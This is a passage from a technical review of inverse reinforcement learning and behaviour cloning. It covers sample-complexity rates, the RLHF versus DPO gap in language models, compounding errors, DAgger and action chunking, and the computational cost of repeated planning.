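Suppose traffic jams happen on one day in ten, but three of a driver's ten recorded trips include one. The game compares the recorded minutes, including those spent in jams, with the model's expected minutes, so the driver's bad luck can look like a weaker dislike of delay. The likelihood depends only on what the driver chose in each recorded state, so it is less sensitive to luck, but it is harder to maximise. When the dynamics are random, the likelihood problem is generally nonconvex even for a linear reward, so a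 search may get stuck in a local optimum, while the game remains convex. Nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can combine the likelihood's statistical advantage with the game's easy computation.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main result concerns linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as much data. Earlier guarantees for IRL had a rate of 1/√n, which required a hundred times as much data for the same improvement. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the learned policy's log-likelihood for a new demonstration falls short, on average, of the expert's. The same 1/n rate applies to the squared error in the reward weights, once it is scaled by how strongly each weight affects behaviour. If the dynamics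 are deterministic and the reward class contains the expert's reward, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

In that favourable case, the KL error is about d/(2n) when there is plenty of data. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes roads with 14 features, which record the length of each segment by number of lanes, road type, speed limit and toll status. With 1,000 recorded trips, the formula gives an error of 0.007 per trip, however many junctions the city has.

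The 1/n guarantee also holds for misspecified problems, but there it only bounds the distance to the best policy the class allows. For the driver who always takes B, that policy chooses B with probability about 23.5%, so the error stays near −log 0.235 ≈ 1.45 per trip no matter how many trips we record.

BC has the same d/n rate when the expert's policy is log-linear, meaning a softmax of a weighted sum of d features. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore prefer IRL when a reward with few parameters can represent the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly, and BC when a simple log-linear policy can represent the expert but no reward in the class can.

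For a one-off choice among routes, learning a reward differs little from learning a policy directly, because the softmax of the reward is a log-linear policy. The case for IRL is stronger when actions have delayed consequences. Two weights, one on minutes and one on tolls, can determine the right turn at every junction in a city, but each right turn depends on all the roads beyond it. A policy that used only the minutes and toll of the next street would get many of those turns wrong.

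### Simple rewards for language models

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this benefit survives when people use large neural networks, even though these can represent almost any reward. They also argue that it explains a puzzle in the training of language models. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics are deterministic.

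Developers often train these models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the pairs directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to them, then trains the policy on its own answers, using the reward model's scores. The reward model adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward and policy classes match, but RLHF usually does better in practice.

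One proposed explanation is the generation-verification gap: for many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A reward function that scores paths through a maze only has to distinguish walls and the exit from open space, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. Even if a network could represent very complicated rewards, ordinary training tends to find simple ones, which take less data to learn. The RL stage then searches only among policies that are good for a simple reward. On this account, the restriction to simple rewards comes from how networks learn, so the designer doesn't have to build it into the reward class.

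To test this, they trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model was the same network as the policy with a new final layer, started from the same checkpoint and used the same pairs. The two-stage method sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst, so both methods used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less of the data.

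The evidence gave less support to several other explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage barely helped, so the advantage did not come from the extra training examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed fairly simple.

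The hypothesis also predicts where the advantage should vanish. One such case is a two-word summary, which takes almost no planning, and there the second stage raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the other case, summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with one particular human summary. A perfect judge would have to memorise that summary for every post, and could then write it out. The second stage brought no improvement in this case.

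The two-word test used GPT-4o instead of human raters, so it changed the rater as well as the length of the summary. But in a separate experiment with full-length summaries and GPT-4o's preferences, a further round of training with a reward model still improved the DPO policy, so the change of rater is unlikely to explain the result.

The evidence is weaker on why reward models rank answers better than policies do. Any policy can serve as a reward model if we score an answer by its log-probability, but these scores are often less accurate than a separate reward model's. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to generate answers. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to rank answers without learning to generate them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round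 trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The policy-based scores were right for 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, although the policy could not produce a single correct cycle.

Razin and colleagues found a different reason why policy-based scores usually fall short. The scores depend too much on the exact wording of an answer, so paraphrasing or translating it makes them less accurate. This finding undermines part of the generation-verification explanation. There is still a reason for the second stage, though, because the policy in their experiment could recognise good answers but not write them.

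Whether RLHF or DPO does better also depends on what the reward and policy classes leave out. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the best policy. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. For a limited number of samples, n, they also construct a task where only k of d features matter. The error of reward learning can then be as low as roughly (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, these are 35/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

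### Learning from demonstrations alone

Recent experiments come closer to standard IRL because they use an expert's answers without preference data. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model both as a policy that answers questions and as a critic that tries to tell the expert's answer from the policy's. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use a separate model as the judge. In both methods, the critic or judge supplies the reward and keeps learning as the policy improves.

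The table compares them with supervised fine-tuning (the language-model version of BC) and with RL that uses an automatic check of each answer. All figures are percentages of test problems solved. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. In the last task, it must work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Task | Source | Cloning | Learned reward | Automatic check |
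|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown in code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The learned reward beats cloning on four of the five tasks, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of policy space structuring. The demonstrations contain only final answers, so cloning trains the model to answer immediately, while RL lets it discover useful reasoning first. This probably explains most of the difference in multiplication. Molecular formulas fit the criterion for preferring cloning, since counting atoms is a fairly direct mapping from question to answer.

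Cai and colleagues chose mathematics because checking an answer often requires solving the problem, which seems to make it a difficult case for the generation-verification hypothesis. The learned reward still performs better, but their critic receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's, and comparing two answers is easier than checking one from scratch.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give both inverse reinforcement learning and cloning the expert's written reasoning, which makes the comparison fairer. The learned reward did better than cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three versions of the reward each time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with cloning. Part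 of the gain may come from how Fanconi and colleagues labelled the training examples. They counted a model's reasoning as good if its final answer matched the expert's, which is close to a correctness check.

Their results also show the risk of making a reward too detailed. The version that learned from a single judgement at the end of each answer was the best in seven of the nine combinations. On GSM8K, the same model scored only 38.4% with a version that judged every token.

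A reward class can also be too small for the task. Bou and colleagues kept the policy fixed and varied only the size of the judge. On Countdown in code, accuracy rose from 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Size made no such difference in the summary experiments, perhaps because even a small model can distinguish good summaries from bad ones, while the Countdown judges had to assess exact arithmetic without writing out intermediate steps.

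The smallest class of reward functions contains a single fixed reward. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, with a judge that stayed fixed during training and was given the information that the real abstracts were biomedical. The model's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters.

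### Features or a network

People choose between a few hand-designed features, learned features, and a neural network that computes the whole reward. A few hand-designed features are a natural starting point when demonstrations are scarce and experts can list what matters. Their weights are easy to inspect, and we can fix the signs in advance. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a weighted sum of features is often too simple for complex tasks, especially when the input is raw sensor data. It also notes that nonlinear rewards can take any shape, which makes the space to search very large.

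Learned features are a compromise. One approach adds new nonlinear features to a weighted sum as fitting proceeds. Another keeps fixed the internal representation of a network trained for a different purpose and fits only a layer of weights on top. The reward is still linear in those weights, so the game stays convex and the 1/n guarantee applies. The guarantee does not extend to a network in which every layer changes during fitting.

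A neural network makes sense when demonstrations are plentiful and nobody can name the features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used one to turn maps of input features into maps of reward, partly because earlier nonlinear methods scaled badly with more data. In driving, *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that neural networks have outperformed linear rewards, particularly on larger problems. But data can still be too sparse. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) lets the reward of a road depend on the context of the trip, and warns that a large road network has too many combinations of road, turn and context to estimate each one robustly.

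The d/(2n) formula roughly estimates how much log-likelihood per new trip is lost by fitting a richer class. With 200 recorded trips, the loss is about 1/400, or 0.0025, for each extra feature, so ten irrelevant features would lose 0.025. But a single feature that marks tolls above $4 would let the class represent the driver who always takes B, which would remove nearly all of the 1.45 error.

If a class is too narrow, the fit is about equally poor on the demonstrations used for training and on those held out, and more data does not improve it. A cloned policy that predicts held-out choices much better, in states like those in the training data, is further evidence that the class leaves the expert out. (It may lack a feature that the expert cares about, or combine the right features in the wrong way.)

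If the class of reward functions is too wide, the fitted reward will match the training demonstrations far better than the held-out ones. Rewards fitted to two halves of the data will also lead to different actions on the same new problem. The held-out set is more useful if it includes roads or tasks that the training data lacks, because a reward that only copies the policy's log-probabilities can pass any test on familiar roads or tasks.

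## Whether inferring a reward prevents compounding errors

Held-out demonstrations test a policy only in situations that the expert reached. Once the policy acts for itself, its own mistakes affect which situations it reaches next. A cloned steering policy that drifts half a metre towards the kerb gets a view of the road that a careful driver never recorded. It is likely to steer worse there and drift further. Protection against such compounding errors is the last of the three benefits that advocates claim for IRL.

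### How one mistake can cost a whole episode

Suppose that a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in states like the expert's. Suppose also that one wrong action leaves it lost for the rest of the episode, and that every lost step costs 1. The probability that it is lost by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is at most εt. Adding this up over the episode gives

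expected loss = Σ_t [ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ] ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon. If the policy instead got back on track straight after each mistake, the expected loss would be only εT. With ε = 0.001, the two cases look like this:

| Horizon T | Loss if each error costs one step | Loss if the first error is final |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
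| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss in the last column. The growth has slowed by the time the horizon reaches 1,000 steps because the loss cannot exceed the length of the episode. The square law therefore applies to policies that usually finish an episode without a mistake.

The argument assumes that a small error rate ε in the expert's states does not limit the error rate elsewhere, and that the policy never returns to those states once it leaves them.

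### What practice adds

In the inner loop of IRL, the policy visits the states that its own mistakes lead to, and the reward player in the two-player game scores it on whole episodes. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) formalises this intuition as a bound.

Assume that every reward in the class lies between −1 and 1 at each step, and that the class contains the expert's true reward r. Suppose the algorithm stops at a policy π that falls short of the expert by at most ε per step, or εT per episode, under every reward f in the class. Then

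J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ max over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ] ≤ εT.

The first inequality holds because r is one of the possible choices of f. (Swamy and colleagues scale the payoff differently and get 2εT.) The argument applies to any method that solves the game, regardless of the number of states.

For cloning, they write the same shortfall in terms of the actions taken in the expert's states:

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) = E[ Σ_t ( Q^π(s_t, a_t) − average of Q^π(s_t, a) over the learner's actions a ) ]

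The expectation is over the expert's episodes, and Q^π(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the learner's policy from then on. The reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, but Q^π can be anywhere from −T to T, because one action may affect the rewards for the rest of the episode. A mismatch of ε per step can therefore reduce the learner's total reward by up to εT for each of the T steps, or εT² overall, again up to a constant.

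For example, suppose a car starts beside a cliff. A wrong action at the first step sends it over the edge, and it then incurs a loss of 1 at each of the episode's 100 steps. A cloned policy with an average error rate of 0.001 per step may make all its errors at the first step, which gives it a 10% chance of going over and an expected loss of 10. In the game, under a reward of −1 for every step after the fall, this policy would fall short of the expert by an average of 0.1 per step. To bring this shortfall down to 0.001, the policy must reduce its chance of falling to 0.1%, which lowers its expected loss to 0.1.

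The linear bound requires that the learner has an accurate simulator or the real environment to practise in, and that the algorithm solves the game to a small error. Solving the game can require a hard search. In a branching problem with three actions and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible episodes, whereas cloning only has to choose among three actions at each of ten given states. Practice can begin in the expert's states to make the search easier, but avoiding quadratic growth then takes a further condition, as *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows.

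The bound also shifts some of the difficulty into achieving a small ε. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 at every step and never recovers loses 4.9 at T = 100 and 18.8 at T = 200, regardless of how it was trained. In the game, those losses are shortfalls of 0.049 and 0.094 per step, so mistakes must become rarer as episodes get longer to keep the shortfall fixed. Swamy and colleagues prove that when a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, an error rate of κ can lead to a loss of order κT² even for a learner that practises. Practice helps because the algorithm can measure the loss from each mistake and prioritise avoiding the most harmful ones.

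Their experiments with simulated robots give this some support. On HalfCheetah, a running task, their reward-matching method learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed. But with enough demonstrations, cloning also matched the expert on both tasks they tried, which suggests that its errors rarely compounded there.

### Asking the expert is a different remedy

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard alternative. It runs the learned policy, has the expert label each state the policy reached with the right action, adds these labelled states to the training data, and trains the policy again. After a few rounds, the data include the states that the policy's mistakes lead to and the actions the expert would take to recover.

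DAgger and IRL both let the learner practise, so it is easy to credit one with the other's results. IRL needs the expert only for the demonstrations, because the inferred reward can then be used to evaluate new behaviour, whereas DAgger needs the expert during training to supply the correct actions for the states the learner reaches.

How much those answers help depends on recoverability. The recoverability constant μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

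μ = max over s and a of [ Q^E(s, expert's action) − Q^E(s, a) ]

Here Q^E is the total reward when the expert makes all later choices. Missing a turn in a city may add a minute to the trip, since the next street leads back, while missing a motorway exit may add twenty. On the cliff road, no later action helps, so μ is as large as T.

The table gives Swamy and colleagues' upper bounds, ignoring constants. The rows show how loss grows with the horizon, but they cannot be used to rank the methods on a particular task because the error ε measures a different mismatch in each row.

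| Method | Practises in the environment | Asks the expert during training | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | No | No | εT² |
| IRL | Yes | No | εT |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | μεT |

### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

The quadratic argument holds ε fixed while the horizon grows. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that ε is often the wrong quantity to hold fixed, and that cloning looks much better when it is not. They assume the problem is realizable, which means the class of candidate policies contains the expert's.

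Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Instead of counting wrong steps, let p be the probability that an episode contains any step at which the learner and the expert would choose differently. Up to the first disagreement, both follow the same path, so p is the same whichever of them is in control. Episodes without a disagreement lose nothing. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then

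J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ R × p.

When each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss is at most pT.

To see how large p can be, suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Each demonstration eliminates every candidate that would have acted differently at any point in it. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a share p of episodes survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 demonstrations, we can be 95% sure that no surviving candidate disagrees in more than 9.9% of episodes. This limit doesn't depend on the horizon, so the bound on the loss is 9.9 for 100 steps and 19.8 for 200.

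The earlier example changes in the same way. At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes a mistake in 9.5% of episodes. For that share to stay the same at T = 200, ε has to fall to 0.0005. The expected loss is then 9.7, compared with 18.8 if ε stays at 0.001.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version for cloning with logarithmic loss, which is −log π(a | s) for each recorded action. Minimising this loss makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is what cloning usually does. With N candidate policies, the clone loses at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n in reward with probability 1 − δ. Minimising the number of wrong actions can do equally well if the policies are deterministic and the optimiser finds a perfect fit. If the fit is imperfect, the extra factor of T can return, but it does not with logarithmic loss.

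Their results for deterministic experts depend on whether the policy shares its parameters across steps. N₁ is the largest number of candidates for any single step, and the table leaves out constants.

| Rewards | Parameters shared across steps | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most R | R log N / n | T R log N₁ / n |
| Up to 1 at each step | T log N / n | T² log N₁ / n |

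The quadratic penalty remains in the bottom right corner, where DAgger can reduce it if mistakes are recoverable. Almost all practical imitation learning belongs in the middle column, though, because a neural network normally uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order T/n across all such problems, even if it knows the dynamics and can query the expert. An IRL learner can learn only the dynamics from practising in the environment, so the same limit applies to IRL.

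Experts who vary their actions are harder to imitate. Two drivers with identical policies will sometimes choose differently by chance, so p no longer measures error. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the worst-case loss is of order T√(log N / n). A tenfold longer horizon therefore requires a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same loss, and querying the expert doesn't remove this requirement in general. The increase is only tenfold if no single action can change the total reward by more than a fixed amount when the expert makes the later choices.

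Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks by moving its joints, and on Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The cloned policy's shortfall hardly changed with the horizon on Walker2d and shrank slightly on Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data. (A constant shortfall on this scale means that the unscaled loss grows in proportion to T.)

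The experiments met the theory's assumptions by design, with deterministic experts and an imitator that had the same network architecture as the expert. In two other tasks the shortfall rose with the horizon, slightly in a simple driving game and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings of brackets requiring a more complicated policy. They found that the expert network's weights also grew with the horizon, which fits that explanation.

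Realizability matters most here. If even the best candidate policy errs at a rate ε₀ per step, this error's contribution to the loss can again grow as ε₀T². Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner then needs practice to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes lead to large losses.

### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements makes sense for turns at a junction or words in a sentence. But a steering angle is a real number, and a learned policy will almost never output exactly the expert's angle. Every episode therefore contains a disagreement, so p is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the loss is no more than the maximum. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. A learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n from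 n exact samples, but the probability of matching it exactly at a new point is zero.

They also prove that cloning's error can grow much faster than quadratically in such problems. The proof constructs seemingly easy tasks, in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. A learner can predict the expert's actions accurately in the expert's states. Yet for any algorithm that returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and has the same amount of randomness everywhere, there is a task of T steps in which the error in use is at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the error in training, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

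The proof relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. For example, two cars might respond differently to the wheel, so that each driver's habits keep their own car straight but would make the other car weave more and more widely. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which car it will drive. Letting go of the wheel would be safe in both cars, but it would not reproduce what the driver did. Any policy that does reproduce it will destabilise one of the cars, and in that car each small error will produce a larger one.

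This result also covers IRL if the algorithm does not interact with the environment after receiving the demonstrations. Inferring a reward therefore does not prevent compounding errors by itself. The algorithm must also either interact with the environment or know its dynamics, which would let it consider only policies that keep the system stable.

The theorem concerns the worst task in a family, and many real tasks are easier. Walker2d, for instance, has continuous actions, and cloning performed well on it over 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error when the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But they show that if the system is unstable when left alone, no algorithm using only the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid this growth in the worst case.

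### Cheaper repairs for cloning

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways to reduce compounding errors without a reward or repeated questions to the expert.

Action chunking means the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before it observes the state again. This interrupts the loop in which an error changes the state and the new state produces a worse action. If the system is stable by itself, the disturbance fades while the chunk runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error in deployment is at most a constant times the error in training, regardless of the horizon. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action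 does not give this guarantee.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the policy outputs. For systems that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add noise while the expert is demonstrating. The machine executes the expert's action plus a small random push, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's corrections to small deviations. Some demonstrations should stay free of noise, since the pushes also move the machine off the path the learner should follow.

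Their theory requires only one round of data collection. On HalfCheetah, cloning with strong enough noise matched more elaborate methods that repeatedly query the expert. On Humanoid, another simulated body, DAgger sometimes did worse than cloning with noise, partly because its early policies performed so badly that they led to unhelpful states.

Chunking may work for a different reason in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking mainly helps policies with short memories copy experts with long ones. A person who pauses before inserting a part remembers how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of it, so it may pause forever or keep lining up the part without inserting it. Carrying out a whole chunk of actions gets the policy past that point.

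One experiment compared human and programmed experts on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into the table top. When a person supplied the demonstrations, the best policies carried out a chunk of actions of intermediate length before taking a new observation. When a program supplied them using only the observations available to the policy, the best policy took a new observation after every action. Adding hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program restored the advantage of chunks.

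Compounding errors mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the expert program without hidden pauses, executing four actions at a time was best, but this advantage disappeared with 200. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections changed the best number of actions only slightly for that expert, and not noticeably for the one with hidden pauses. A longer memory worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with pauses, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two frames.

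This conflicts with one of Zhang and colleagues' results. On a tool-hanging task, longer chunks sharply raised the success rate even though the policy could see the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations may explain it. Another possibility is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only the successes made the remaining demonstrations depend on history. Both explanations are plausible, and neither group's experiments show which mechanism matters more across robotics.

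### What a queryable expert adds

If cloning with logarithmic loss already avoids the quadratic penalty, the observed benefits of querying the expert need another explanation. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, attribute them to what the learner has to represent. An expert's policy may include many arbitrary choices, such as which of three equally fast lanes to use. A learner that copies the policy must reproduce all of these choices, but a function that gives the value of each action can rate the three lanes equally.

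In the OVI algorithm, the learner acts, the expert supplies actions for the states the learner reaches, and a class of possible value functions is used to determine which differences from the expert matter. OVI provably works efficiently if this class contains the expert's value function, even when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. The same assumption is provably not enough for learning from recorded demonstrations alone. Without stronger conditions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

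In control experiments, Viano and colleagues used an expert network 64 units wide and gave the learners progressively narrower networks. OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method without queries, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Since DAgger also queries the expert, queries alone cannot account for the gain, which required both queries and value functions.

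These results favour keeping an expert available, but they do not carry over to IRL. As Viano and colleagues note, an IRL learner interacts with the environment or knows its dynamics, but never queries the expert.

### Deciding whether cloning is enough

Some features of a task can be checked before any training.

| Feature | Cloning is probably enough | Compounding is a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
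| Actions | Choices from a list, such as turns or words | Continuous quantities, such as angles or forces |
| After a small error | The system settles down again | The error grows or ends the episode |
| Expert | Acts the same way in the same state | Varies from one occasion to the next |
| Learner | Can represent the expert's policy and sees what the expert sees | Has a smaller network, fewer sensors or a shorter memory |
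| Demonstrations | Many, including recoveries from small errors | Few, all close to one ideal path |

A task with most of its features in the middle column is a good candidate for cloning with logarithmic loss. For other tasks, training a cloned policy first still makes sense, because it takes few resources and the following tests can show whether the policy's errors compound.

1. **Run longer episodes.** Let the same policy run for T, 2T and 4T steps, and compare its loss with the expert's at each length. If the loss roughly doubles each time, the mistakes are isolated. If it nearly quadruples, they compound. At an error rate of 0.001, only about one 100-step episode in ten contains a mistake, so a few dozen runs will not be enough to tell. The longer episodes should also contain the same kinds of situation as the short ones, or the loss may rise simply because the task has become harder.
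2. **Perturb the start.** Begin with the car half a metre from the centre of its lane, or the gripper a centimetre to one side, and measure whether the deviation shrinks or grows. Have the expert start from the same places if possible, since a start from which even the expert cannot recover reveals little about the policy.
3. **Compare error rates in two sets of states.** Measure how often the policy disagrees with the expert in held-out demonstrations, and then in states that the policy reached by itself. An error rate of 0.1% in the first set and 5% in the second would be clear evidence of compounding. This test needs the expert again, but only for one session. For continuous actions, compare the average size of the error instead.

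A failure in these tests can have other causes. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late. If a policy stalls or repeats the same movement, a longer memory may be enough to fix it, and is worth trying before anything more demanding.

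If errors do compound, the easiest fixes are to collect more demonstrations, to predict actions in chunks if the system is stable by itself, and to add noise while recording demonstrations if it is not. If these fail, DAgger suits a project whose expert can keep answering questions, while IRL suits one that has a good simulator but no further access to the expert. A policy trained by IRL should go through the same tests, because an algorithm that stops before it has solved the game between policy and reward can return a policy that still drifts away from the states the expert visited.

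## What it costs to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every reward

IRL can limit compounding errors because its learner practises in the environment, but that practice also takes the most resources. Whenever the algorithm changes the reward, it has to resume searching for a policy, because the previous one may no longer be the best. Researchers are still trying to avoid this repeated search. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), for example, proposes a method that trains the reward and the policy once each to avoid "computationally expensive" loops.

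### One pass through the loops

When the dynamics are unknown, a typical run looks like this:

```
choose a starting reward r and a starting policy π
repeat for each new reward:                    (outer loop)
    repeat until π is good enough for r:       (inner loop)
        run π and record what happens          <- interaction
        improve the value estimates and π      <- computation
    run π again to measure its behaviour       <- interaction
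    compare it with the demonstrations         <- a little computation
    change r in the expert's favour            <- a little computation
return r, π or both
```

Changing the reward takes the least work. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the change takes one subtraction and one small step per weight. If the dynamics are known, computation can replace both kinds of interaction. In maximum causal entropy IRL, as Rawat and Rust describe it, a backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations to get the policy, and a forward pass then computes how often that policy visits each state.

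In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) report how much training their baseline needed on four simulated robots. Each round used 5,000 environment steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to measure its behaviour for the reward update. Reaching 70% of the expert's return took from 126 rounds (1.9 million steps) on Hopper, a one-legged robot, to 296 rounds (4.4 million steps) on Walker2d. The baseline kept training the same policy from round to round. If it had trained a new policy for, say, a million steps in each of the 296 rounds, the total would have been nearly 300 million.

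### Dual and primal algorithms

The game between a reward player and a policy player can cycle if each always makes its best move against the other. Suppose an expert takes each of two roads half the time, and the learner always takes the first. The best reward against this learner favours the second road. The best policy for that reward always takes the second road, so the next reward favours the first, and the learner switches back.

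To prevent this, one player has to change slowly, by responding to everything the other has done so far and not only to the latest move. Formally, this player must have no regret, meaning that its average result approaches that of the best single move it could have repeated throughout. Swamy and colleagues call an algorithm dual if the reward changes slowly and primal if the policy does.

| | Reward | Policy | Problem to solve in each round |
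|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Changes slowly, in response to all past policies | Best response to the current reward | RL with the current reward |
| Primal | Best response to the latest policy | Changes slowly, in response to all past rewards | RL with the average of all rewards so far |

Most IRL algorithms are dual. Maximum causal entropy IRL is one of them, since its weights change in small gradient steps.

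A primal algorithm might seem cheaper because its policy changes slowly. But in the standard version, the policy player maximises the average of all the rewards so far, plus an entropy bonus. This average is itself a reward function, so finding the best policy for it is a full reinforcement learning problem. (Adversarial methods save work by taking only a partial step towards that policy.)

### The cost when the dynamics are known

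Value iteration is the simplest way to find the best policy in a finite MDP with known dynamics. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest that any action offers, counting the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. One sweep updates every state. For each state and action, it averages over every possible next state, so it takes about |A||S|² operations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a sweep takes about 4 million operations.

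Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the number of sweeps k that cuts the error a thousandfold satisfies 0.99ᵏ = 0.001, so

k = ln 1000 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 687.

One reward therefore takes 687 × 4 million ≈ 2.7 billion operations, and an outer loop that tries 200 rewards takes about 550 billion.

A computer that performs ten billion operations a second would finish in under a minute, so repeated planning is practical at this size. But with 100,000 states, each sweep takes 10,000 times as many operations, and the same run would take more than six days. If every action leads to a single known next state, as a turn at a junction does, a sweep of the 1,000-state problem takes 4,000 operations instead of 4 million.

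Policy iteration, the main alternative, solves a system of |S| linear equations to find the exact value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best under those values, and repeats. Solving the equations takes on the order of |S|³ operations, here a billion, but Rawat and Rust note that a few rounds are enough. The figures in the table are for an assumed five rounds.

| Discount factor | Sweeps of value iteration | Value iteration, operations per reward | Policy iteration, operations per reward |
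|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.26 billion | 5 billion |
| 0.99 | 687 | 2.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 0.999 | 6,904 | 28 billion | 5 billion |

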